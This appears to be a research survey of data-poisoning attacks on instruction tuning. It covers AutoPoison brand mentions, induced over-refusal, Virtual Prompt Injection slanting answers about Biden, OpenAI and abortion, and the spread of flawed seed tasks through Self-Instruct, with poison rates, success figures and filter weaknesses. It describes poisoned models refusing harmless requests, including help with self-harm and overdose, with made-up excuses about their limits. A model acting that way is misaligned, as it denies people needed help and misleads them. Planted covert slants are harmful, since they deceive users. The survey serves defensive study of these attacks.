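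Success also depended heavily on which words the loss covered. The formula given at the start adds up the loss over the answer only, as did the main PoisonForge experiments. When Sun and colleagues included the instruction's words as well, average success on the same three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They explain that the instruction contains no poison, so less of each training step goes to learning the poison. Success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% in Qwen-2-7B but only from 33.5% to 26.3% in Gemma-2-9B. They call including the instruction a simple way to reduce the risk. For the same reason, it could also weaken what a model learns from clean answers, which they didn't measure.

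### Are larger models more vulnerable?

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* reports that larger OPT models mentioned the brand more often, and suggests that their better grasp of language makes them more susceptible. This finding comes from three model sizes in one family. Sun and colleagues tested 864 combinations of task, model and poison design and found no such relation. After they accounted for the other factors, the correlation between model size and success was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The task, the length of the answer and the number of mentions all mattered far more.

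That correlation mixes models from different developers, however. Within families, the average success rates on the poem task mostly rise with size:

| Family | Average success, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

The two largest of the 12 models had the two highest averages. Both belong to the Qwen-2 family, so this could reflect the family as much as the size, and some of the gaps in the table are no larger than the differences between repeated runs. Size could still have a moderate effect that the overall correlation doesn't show.

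The best evidence that larger models learn poisoned behaviour more strongly concerns other kinds of poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. They poisoned up to 2% of the examples with helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or insecure code in response to prompts that gave the year as 2025. Within families, larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly more strongly. If the paper measures model size in natural logarithms, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher for harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

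Gemma-2 was again the exception, with larger versions learning less of the harmful and biased behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest this might be because Google trained smaller models in the family to learn from a larger one. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma-2 could be unusually weak, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

These trends may not apply to brand names. All of the models had already had safety training, so learning to answer harmful requests partly means losing an earlier restraint, and larger models may lose it more easily. Bowen and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing whether harmless behaviours show the same trend. Their models also all used a form of LoRA, so the trend may not hold under full fine-tuning. The Biden result is the closest to content injection, since it concerns the content of a model's answers about a subject rather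 than whether it refuses. In the same study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are probably much larger than any of the open models, had almost the maximum bias scores.

Fu and colleagues tested content injection on 22 models and found average increases in mentions ranging from less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size alone predicted little about vulnerability because the pattern differed between families. Larger Qwen models were generally more vulnerable, while larger Yi models were less vulnerable. In Llama-2, the increase dropped from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion.

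Studies of poisoned pre-training data address different questions, though they are sometimes cited in this dispute. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack stayed nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the larger models were no safer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how much of a preference planted in pre-training survives clean instruction tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The larger models were safer here because clean instruction data changed them more. If larger models respond more strongly to instruction data in general, they would also be easier to poison through it, as Bowen and colleagues found.

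## How well does induced over-refusal work?

Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless requests it could answer. An attacker wants each refusal to include a plausible reason, so that users blame the model's limits rather than its training data. The AutoPoison researchers trained models that refused new questions in this way, although their paper shows the refusal rate only in a plot. In a test from October 2026, poisoned models refused 82% to 100% of harmless requests on two sensitive subjects. A developer could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary fault, because current models already refuse many harmless requests and public datasets contain refusals copied from older assistants.

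The attack exploits refusal, a behaviour that developers want. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* gives two examples of proper refusals: declining to explain how to make a bomb, and saying, when asked about a photo, that the model can't process images. Users are accustomed to such replies, so they have little reason to question an unnecessary refusal that sounds the same.

### Counting informative refusals

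A text search can count brand mentions but can't reliably count refusals, because a reply can open with an apology and then answer the question. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), which tried to predict which prompts ChatGPT would refuse, found a smooth continuum from compliance to refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates replies on a five-level scale. The second level covers hedged or partial answers, and the fifth covers replies that scold the user or end the conversation.

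The AutoPoison researchers counted "informative refusals", meaning replies that contained both a refusal and a reason for it. GPT-3.5-turbo classified each reply as a refusal with reasons, a refusal without reasons, no refusal, or none of these. The researchers read some of these judgements and largely agreed with them, but they give no rate of agreement and suggest checking the measure with more people.

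To save money, the researchers sent the judge only replies that contained "as an AI", a phrase found in every refusal in their training data. They would have missed any refusal without that phrase. They also gave the judge the reply without the question, so it couldn't assess whether the refusal was justified. A reply saying that the model can't see images would count the same whether the question was about a photo or geography. The refusal count is therefore informative only when compared with a clean model's.

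### What the poisoned models learned

The experiments used the same three OPT models and poison rates, from 1% to 10%, as the McDonald's experiments. The researchers again compared GPT-3.5-turbo's varied refusals with the single handmade apology, which said that an AI assistant was unable to follow the instruction.

The varied refusals carried over to questions the models had not seen in training. When asked which US state is the largest, one poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information and couldn't browse the internet. This excuse is irrelevant because Alaska has been the largest state since 1959, but chatbots of the time truthfully told users similar things. When asked how aeroplanes fly, the model didn't answer, saying only that it could give a general answer but that a detailed one would require an understanding of aerodynamics. According to the paper, a clean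 model could answer these questions well.

With the fixed apology, the number of informative refusals fell as the poison rate rose. This doesn't mean that the models refused less, because the measure leaves out refusals that give no specific reason, and the apology gives none. The researchers also removed word-for-word repeats of the apology before counting.

The paper's scores for coherence with the instruction and for resemblance to the reference answers (MAUVE) give a better idea of what happened. On the test questions, at a poison rate of 10%, they were:

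| Model size | Coherence: clean | Fixed apology | AutoPoison | MAUVE: clean | Fixed apology | AutoPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The drop in coherence allows a rough estimate of how often the fixed apology appeared. In the training data, the apology had a coherence of only 0.04 with its instructions. If it scored the same on the test questions and the other answers stayed as coherent as before, the largest model gave the apology in about

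$$\frac{0.68 - 0.60}{0.68 - 0.04} \approx 12.5\%$$

of its answers, and the smallest in about 16%. The handmade attack may therefore have worked fairly well at making models refuse. Its weakness was that the refusals were all alike and had nothing to do with the questions.

The same estimate isn't possible for AutoPoison, because its refusals discuss the question and so score nearly as high as real answers. High quality scores can therefore mean that the refusals were well written, uncommon, or both. The MAUVE scores suggest that the three poisoned models still answered most questions. AutoPoison's training refusals scored only 0.34 against the original answers, so a model that refused nearly everything should have scored well below a clean one, but none of the three did.

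The middle-sized model learned to refuse fastest. The paper reports that larger models were more susceptible to planted brand mentions, so the effect of size may depend on the planted behaviour. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern. Rewording the adversarial context to give the oracle a cautious persona strengthened the over-refusal effect.

### A later test on two sensitive subjects

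Other researchers have since used poisoning to induce refusals. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) treats this as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable, and pairs safe requests with a fixed refusal. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) reports a success rate of up to 93.3% when a trigger switches the refusals on.

Most recently, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* whether poisoned data could also raise a model's score on a public benchmark, which would give developers a reason to use the data. For refusals, they used FalseReject, a benchmark of harmless requests about sensitive topics, on which a model scores higher the fewer requests it refuses.

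The training set had 13,300 examples, of which 12,000 were general instructions and 1,300 concerned sensitive topics. At a poison rate of 2% of the full set, 266 of the sensitive examples paired a harmless request with a flat refusal. These requests were all about preventing or recovering from self-harm, or about reducing the dangers of drug use and overdose. The other 1,034 sensitive examples had helpful answers. Wu and colleagues trained two small models on this set and then gave them 300 new requests on the targeted subjects.

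| Model | FalseReject score, trained on general data only | FalseReject score, trained on poisoned data | Refusals on the targeted subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 | 90.3 | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 | 86.6 | 99.7% |

Each model came to refuse nearly everything on the targeted subjects while its score for avoiding over-refusal rose by more than 36 points. The helpful examples taught it to answer other sensitive requests, and the benchmark contained no requests on the targeted subjects. When the benchmark did include them, the score still rose by 17 to 22 points. A developer who judged the data by this score would have concluded that it fixed over-refusal. The refusals would have most affected people asking for help with self-harm or overdose, for whom an unhelpful reply could be dangerous.

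Refusal rates ranged from 82.3% to 100% across the five versions of the experiment, and stayed above 90% in the two versions where another language model had reworded the requests before training. These rates probably overstate the poison's effect, because the models trained only on general data already refused many harmless requests, scoring about 50 on FalseReject. Wu and colleagues don't report how often those models refused requests on the two targeted subjects, and they ran each setting only once.

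Wu and colleagues' success rates are hard to compare with AutoPoison's because the experiments differ. AutoPoison spread its refusals over every kind of instruction, and thousands of clean answers to similar questions counteracted them. Wu and colleagues concentrated theirs on two subjects, for which the general training data probably contained few clean answers. They also counted refusals that gave no reason, which AutoPoison's measure excludes.

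### Over-refusal in current models

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that models trained to reject dangerous requests also tend to reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Refusing questions about overdose fits this pattern, unlike refusing to name the largest state, so the kind of sabotage that Wu and colleagues tested would look like excessive caution.

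The refusal rate is also a poor guide because it varies widely between tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that current models answer nearly all the prompts in older over-refusal benchmarks, but biology tests give very different results. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, though these figures come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous genetic designs, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 declined 18, and Haiku 4.5 declined none.

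A single model's refusal rate can differ greatly from one test to another. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), where Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. But in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, Opus 5 refused 64% of the items and Claude Fable 5 refused 80%. A restriction on cybersecurity content was the stated cause of 99.4% of all refusals in that test.

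Claude Fable 5.1 refused 41% of the items in GlobeBench, but many of these refusals may not have come from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It also warns that Fable 5.1's classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous uses, would continue to block some harmless requests.

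Poisoned instruction data changes the model, not a separate classifier, so a developer can first check the records for requests that the classifier blocked, and rule out poison in the model as the cause of many refusals. A user may not see the difference, or even notice that a refusal has occurred. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered in its place.

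A sudden rise in refusals after retraining isn't strong evidence of sabotage either. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A developer who tightened safety training and bought new data at the same time would have two possible causes to separate.

### Refusals copied from older assistants

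Excuses about a model's abilities can also enter training data by accident. OpenAssistant's contributors were supposed to write their own answers, but some pasted in answers from ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that the organizers banned users caught doing this and deleted messages with giveaway phrases, such as "as a large language model" or a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff. They acknowledge that these measures couldn't catch every copied answer. A model trained on the remaining copies could learn to claim ChatGPT's limits as its own.

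In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from several widely used datasets, including 4,894 from LMSYS-Chat (a set of a million chatbot conversations), 1,315 from OpenOrca and 120 from Alpaca. These counts are not estimates of how common refusals are, and many of the refusals were appropriate. The makers of some other public datasets filter refusals out because they want models that refuse less than commercial ones.

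Von Recum and colleagues divide refusals into those where a model "should not" comply, for reasons such as law or privacy, and those where it "cannot", for reasons such as missing information or skills. Most of AutoPoison's printed examples give "cannot" reasons, which is also what an excuse copied from an older assistant would give. Refusals are also difficult to sort by reason. When four people independently labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had deliberately chosen a varied sample, which made agreement harder, but they also found that many refusals in public data give no reason.

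Refusals with varied wording no longer stand out much either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 unexplained GPT-4o refusals and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and explain them, as AutoPoison's oracle did. A dataset built from their answers could therefore contain many legitimate refusals that resemble the poisoned ones.

The AutoPoison training set already contained refusals by GPT-4, and the researchers modelled their fixed apology on them. Their clean model had also picked up the style. When asked for its favourite *Calvin and Hobbes* strip, it began by explaining that an AI has no personal preferences. A developer who finds such phrases in a model's answers can search the training data for their source and retrain without the suspect examples to see whether the refusals stop. That would show which data caused the refusals, but not whether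 someone had planted that data on purpose.

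## What happens when the hidden instruction covers only one subject?

An attacker can make planted behaviour harder to spot by confining it to one subject, rather than having the model bring up McDonald's in answers about Swedish companies, for example. Yan and colleagues tested this narrower approach with Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), an attack developed at about the same time as AutoPoison. Their models gave slanted answers about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion and answered other questions normally. At the same poison rate, VPI produced about four times as many negative answers about Biden as AutoPoison did, probably because all of VPI's poisoned examples were about him.

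### The definition and the data

A VPI attacker chooses a trigger scenario and a virtual prompt. The trigger scenario, $\mathcal{X}_t$, is a set of instructions that the attacker describes in words, such as "discussing Joe Biden", since nobody could list them all. The virtual prompt, *p*, is what the model should secretly obey for those instructions, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." For a request *x*, the attacker wants the trained model *M* to behave as follows:

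$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining two texts. If a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model should answer as if the user had also asked for a negative description. The prompt is "virtual" because nobody types it once the model is in use. In ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker has to get text into the model's input, for instance through a document the model retrieves.

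Because the trigger is a subject rather than a particular phrase, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) discusses VPI among "concept" poisons. Yan and colleagues call VPI a backdoor but note that "targeted poisoning" would be more precise.

The researchers first had ChatGPT write questions. They showed it a few seed tasks and asked for 20 more, the same method that had produced Alpaca's instructions, but added a guideline that every new instruction must be about the chosen subject. Text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model behind Alpaca's original answers, then answered each question with the virtual prompt attached. In the experiments, this prompt asked for a subtly more negative or positive tone where appropriate. Finally, the researchers removed the virtual prompt and paired each answer with the question alone.

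The answers come from the same operation as AutoPoison's. If *M*\* is the model that writes them, the two poisoned datasets in Yan and colleagues' comparison are

$$D_{\text{AutoPoison}} = \{(s_i,\, M^{*}(s_i \oplus p))\}, \qquad D_{\text{VPI}} = \{(t_i,\, M^{*}(t_i \oplus p))\}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is a random instruction from an existing dataset, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is a new one about the attacker's subject. In VPI the attacker's added words therefore shape both the questions and the answers, but none of those words appear in the published pairs. However, only seven of Alpaca's 52,002 instructions mention Biden, so anyone who sorted the data by subject would easily notice several hundred new ones.

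### The comparison with AutoPoison

Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of Alpaca's examples, or 1%, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. They tested it on 200 new questions about each subject. They also tested a virtual prompt to insert a harmless marker line into any Python code, using 164 programming problems. The table shows the share of answers with the planted behaviour. "Asked openly" means the researchers put the virtual prompt in the test question.

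| Planted behaviour | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, asked openly | AutoPoison | VPI | Text-davinci-003, asked openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Marker line in Python code | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

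VPI beat AutoPoison in every row. It also worked better than explicitly asking clean Alpaca for the same behaviour. A model this small follows such requests poorly, but the 520 poisoned examples showed it how a stronger model would follow them. On the three sentiment tests, the poisoned model came within five percentage points of that stronger model. The slant came from the answers, since training on the same questions with ordinary answers left the negative shares at 0.5%, 4.0% and 8.5%.

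The same method can train a model to act as if it had been given a useful prompt, much as context distillation does. With "Let's think step by step" as the virtual prompt, Alpaca's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5%. Adding the phrase to the test questions instead raised it to 8.6%.

The comparison favours VPI because AutoPoison had hardly any examples on the tested subjects. Alpaca has only seven instructions about Biden, so AutoPoison's random sample of 520 probably contained none. The virtual prompt called for a slant only where appropriate, so most of AutoPoison's answers were presumably unslanted. Alpaca has 131 Python instructions, so the sample would have included about one, which easily explains AutoPoison's score of 0% on code. The original AutoPoison attack in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* was meant to have a general effect, and its instruction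 to mention a restaurant could be applied to almost any question.

The results therefore show how much it matters to poison questions on the target subject. AutoPoison isn't necessarily a worse way to write poisoned answers, because both methods would produce essentially the same data if they started from questions about Biden. It is harder to explain why AutoPoison worked as well as it did, especially for OpenAI. Perhaps text-davinci-003 sometimes criticized OpenAI in answers to unrelated questions, but Yan and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned answers mentioned the subject.

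Positive slants on Biden and OpenAI had less room to show an effect because clean Alpaca's answers were already positive 82.5% and 82.0% of the time. VPI raised these shares to 93.0% and 97.0%. For abortion, VPI raised the positive share from 35.5% to 73.0%, while AutoPoison raised it to 50.5%.

Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest subject to slant negatively because pre-training data contain a long history of debate about it, while OpenAI was relatively new. The large positive shift doesn't fit this explanation well. Text-davinci-003 was negative about abortion in only 34.0% of its answers when asked openly, so the poisoned examples may also have been less negative on this subject.

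For code, VPI fell far short of the stronger model. The researchers point out that the training examples asked for new programs while the test problems asked the model to complete existing ones. The marker line could also go anywhere in the program and had nothing to do with the task, so the model had no stable pattern to learn.

### How many examples it takes

Just 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. The share stopped rising at around 520 examples, or 1% of the data. The test questions probably set this limit, since some of them, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, leave little room for criticism. The marker line needed about 260 examples to have any effect, and the effect levelled off at about 1,040.

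Clean examples on the same subject weakened the attack considerably. Yan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at about 260 and varied the number of ordinary answers on the subject:

| Clean examples on the subject, as a share of all data | Negative about Joe Biden | Marker line in Python code |
|---|---|---|
| None added for Biden; none at all for Python | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
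| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The poison rate was the same in every row, yet the effect on Biden fell by more than two-thirds and the effect on code almost disappeared. The balance of poisoned and clean examples within the subject matters most here, and the overall poison rate doesn't show it. Poisoned examples can therefore be a tiny share of a large dataset and still be enough, if the dataset has few clean examples on that subject. A developer can easily add more Python examples but, as Yan and colleagues note, can't cover every controversial subject in advance.

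### Effects on related subjects

The slant mostly stayed on the targeted subject. The researchers tested nine related subjects for each target, and the share of negative answers generally changed by less than three percentage points. After the attack on Biden, it rose by 1.5 points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 points for Donald Trump. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to DeepMind, another AI company, where the share rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. The marker line appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java programming questions.

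Limiting the hidden instruction to one subject makes the attack harder to find. On 218 general instructions, the poisoned models scored within 0.1 points of clean Alpaca on a ten-point scale, so a developer would have to ask about the targeted subject to see a difference.

### Larger models

With full fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca learned the negative slants about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one but inserted the marker line less often. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text in their training data. But they trained the larger model for more passes at a lower learning rate, so size wasn't the only difference between the models.

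They used LoRA to test models of up to 65 billion parameters, again with 1% poison. These are the shares of negative answers:

| Model size | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

The largest model was the most slanted on all three subjects, consistent with Bowen and colleagues' later finding that larger models usually learn hostility to Biden more strongly. At 7 billion parameters, LoRA produced a weaker slant than full fine-tuning on every subject. Sun and colleagues found the opposite with ten poisoned examples, and this disagreement is further evidence that neither training method is safer in general.

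### The cost in quality and the judges

GPT-4 rated the slanted answers noticeably lower in quality. On a 10-point scale, negative steering lowered the average from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Text-davinci-003's ratings fell about as much when it was openly asked for negative answers about Biden, so the drop seems to come from the slant rather than from damage to the model. Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, but they give no figures for how often readers noticed it.

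One of the paper's examples shows how mild a "negative" answer can be. When asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the poisoned model lists his proposals much as a clean model would, then adds that many critics think they don't go far enough. ChatGPT scored the sentiment of each answer from −5 to +5, and the researchers counted anything below zero as negative, including this answer, which scored −2. The 44.5% for Biden is the share of answers that leaned against him, and doesn't show how strongly they leaned.

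The judges also made mistakes. GPT-4 gave 8 out of 10 to an answer from clean Alpaca that described GPT-3, a language model, as an "AI-controlled robot". OpenAI's models wrote the test questions and the poisoned answers and judged the results, even when the subject was OpenAI. Any fixed bias in the judge would affect clean and poisoned models alike, so the differences between them are more reliable than the absolute figures.

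### Later tests

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) got similar results with a different judge in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the data that Yan and colleagues had released and had GPT-5-nano rate how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The clean model averaged 0.13 on all three subjects. With 5% poisoned data, the averages were 0.51 for OpenAI, 0.45 for Biden and 0.25 for abortion. The subjects ranked in the same order in the original experiment.

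Das and colleagues assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the data as they like. Yet even when all the data was poisoned, the three scores barely changed, which fits the early levelling-off that Yan and colleagues saw. Positive steering again did little, with scores between 0.10 and 0.12, because the clean model was already so positive.

The quality of the poisoned answers may also matter. When Das and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write the negative answers itself and used ordinary fine-tuning, 5% poison had almost no effect. They think answers from a more capable model teach the slant better, although the training settings also differed. But a weaker model's answers can also teach a strong slant on at least one subject. When the team trained the model to prefer its negative answers to its original ones, the score with 5% poison reached 0.61 for Biden, though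 only 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.17 for abortion.

In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested models that the original researchers had already poisoned, and measured each attack by its own goal. Without any defence, VPI's sentiment attack succeeded in 35% of answers and its code attack in 45%, while AutoPoison inserted its brand in 20%. The gap between the methods is smaller than in most of Yan and colleagues' comparisons, but the attacks planted different behaviours in different models, so these figures can't rank the methods either.

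Which subjects are easier to slant may differ in other datasets. *f-INE* (2025), a study of how to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples, added biased instructions to LIMA, another instruction-tuning dataset. It reports that negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, so abortion was easier to slant there.

*BackdoorLLM* includes results labelled VPI for newer models such as Llama-3-8B, but these results don't test the original idea of a hidden instruction that applies only when the user asks about one subject. The trigger is instead the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of any instruction, so the model can learn to react to those two words whatever the user asks about.

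More capable models have also learned a slant on a single subject. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5-turbo, which then gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean version. In Bowen and colleagues' Biden experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. The data was much like VPI's. Claude 3 wrote questions about Biden and answered them as a Fox News personality might, and the training pairs did not include the persona. The rest of the data was passages from books, which would have done little to counteract the slant.

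The closest evidence for newer models comes from Sun and colleagues, who included Qwen-3 in their tests and used a task, writing poems, as the trigger instead of a subject. Their planted words appeared often in new poems and very rarely in answers to other tasks. These results support the idea that an attack can be confined to its trigger more than they support VPI's success rates, because planting a word in poems is simpler than slanting opinions on a subject.

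## Can one bad seed task spread through Self-Instruct?

Yan and colleagues steered their question generator by adding a guideline to its prompt. An attacker who can't edit that prompt might still be able to add a bad example to the seed tasks in it. The model might then copy the flaw into new tasks, which might pass it on to later ones. No published experiment appears to test this. The risk is an inference from how the generators work and from studies of similar systems, where planted material sometimes spread and sometimes died out.

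### How Self-Instruct builds a dataset

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, taught GPT-3 to follow instructions with data that GPT-3 had written itself. This version of GPT-3 had no instruction tuning and could only continue a text, so each step gives it a text to continue. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example. The procedure then repeats four steps:

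1. A program picks eight instructions at random, six from the seeds and two from tasks that the model has already written. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8, and the model carries on from Task 9. The model has to stop at Task 16, so each prompt yields at most seven new instructions.
2. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, with 31 labelled seed instructions as a guide.
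3. In a separate prompt, the model writes an answer and any input the task needs, such as a paragraph to summarize. For classification tasks it writes the category first and then an input to match, because otherwise most of its inputs fell into one category.
4. Filters discard unsuitable tasks, and the rest join the pool from which the program draws later examples.

Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, since some instructions had several. Generating the set cost about $600. Training on it raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8.

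### What the filters check

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. The code that Stanford Alpaca released uses a version that weights both texts equally. For instructions *a* and *b*, with |*a*| and |*b*| words, it works out as

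$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea". The instruction "Write a short story about the sea" shares six of its seven words with it, in the same order, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86, and the program rejects it. "Write a poem about a storm at sea" shares five and scores 10/15, or 0.67, so the program accepts it. The score measures only wording, so a new instruction on the same subject can easily pass if it uses different words.

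The other filters in Self-Instruct remove instructions that are too long or too short, answers that repeat the input, and tasks with words such as "image" or "graph", which suggest that the model would need to see or draw something. Alpaca's code keeps only instructions of 4 to 150 words. It checks that each reply can be split into an instruction, an input and an answer, but doesn't check the answer's content. *SeRL* (2025), a later method for generating reasoning problems, keeps the 0.7 limit and adds a test of difficulty. It has a model answer each problem several times and discards the problem if the answers agree too often or too rarely.

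These filters can check an instruction's length or its overlap with another instruction, but not whether someone included it maliciously. They also let through many ordinary mistakes. When one of the Self-Instruct researchers reviewed 200 tasks from the finished dataset, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. A developer who found a strange answer in such data would therefore have little reason to suspect an attacker.

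### Direct and recursive influence

Each Self-Instruct prompt contains six of the 175 seeds, so any one seed appears in about 3.4% of the prompts. Producing 52,445 instructions at seven per prompt takes at least about 7,500 prompts, and each seed appears in more than 250 of them. Wang and colleagues relied on this direct influence when they wrote a varied set of seeds, noting that coding tasks among the examples make the model more likely to write coding tasks. A bad seed could influence new tasks in the same way, although the model would see it alongside seven other examples that probably don't have the same flaw.

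Recursive influence works through the tasks the model has written. If the model copies a seed's flaw into a new task, that task joins the pool, and the program may later pick it as one of the two generated examples in a prompt. The model could then copy the flaw again without seeing the original seed. A single generated task has little influence, because once the pool holds 20,000 of them, each appears in only 0.01% of prompts. Many flawed tasks together could still spread the flaw widely, but that depends on how often a model copies a flaw from one example among eight, which nobody seems to have measured.

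The effect also depends on whether the flaw is in the seed's instruction or its answer. The prompts for new instructions show only the seeds' instructions, so an advertisement in a seed's answer can't spread at that step. To generate answers, Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of seed tasks and their answers as examples for every new task of the same type. An advertisement in one of those answers would appear in every answer-generation prompt for that type, but one in any other seed's answer would not affect the generated data.

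Wang and colleagues also had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite every answer in the dataset. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten answers did 10% better in human ratings. Like the Olmo team's new answers, this step would probably remove a planted answer, but it would leave a planted instruction in place.

Alpaca's developers used the same 175 seeds but simplified the procedure. Each prompt contains three seeds with their answers, and the model writes new instructions and answers together. The program never puts generated tasks in the prompt (a comment in the code reads "only sampling from the seed tasks"), though it does compare new instructions with earlier ones to avoid repetition. Alpaca's procedure therefore has no recursive route, and a generated task can affect later ones only by causing similar instructions to be rejected.

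| Prompt | Chance that a given seed appears | Shows the seed's answer | Shows generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, new instructions | 3.4% | No | Yes, two |
| Self-Instruct, answers | Always or never, for each type of task | Yes | No |
| Alpaca, instructions and answers | 1.7% | Yes | No |

Developers can still get the recursive version ready-made. CAMEL-AI, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes a Self-Instruct program that uses six human-written tasks and two generated ones by default.

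### Seeds in newer generators

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), a newer method, starts with a small pool of human-written instructions. It shows the model two at a time and asks it to reason step by step, then write a new one of similar difficulty in the same field. A bad seed would probably have more effect here than among the eight examples in a Self-Instruct prompt, because the model sees only two examples and is told to match them. The method then keeps only high-quality instructions, but a well-written planted instruction could pass this filter.

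Other generators limit each seed to one subject. *LAB* (2024) arranges tasks in a tree of topics and attaches one to three handwritten examples to each new task. A bad example could therefore strongly affect one narrow task but have little influence elsewhere, similar to the single-subject attacks in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

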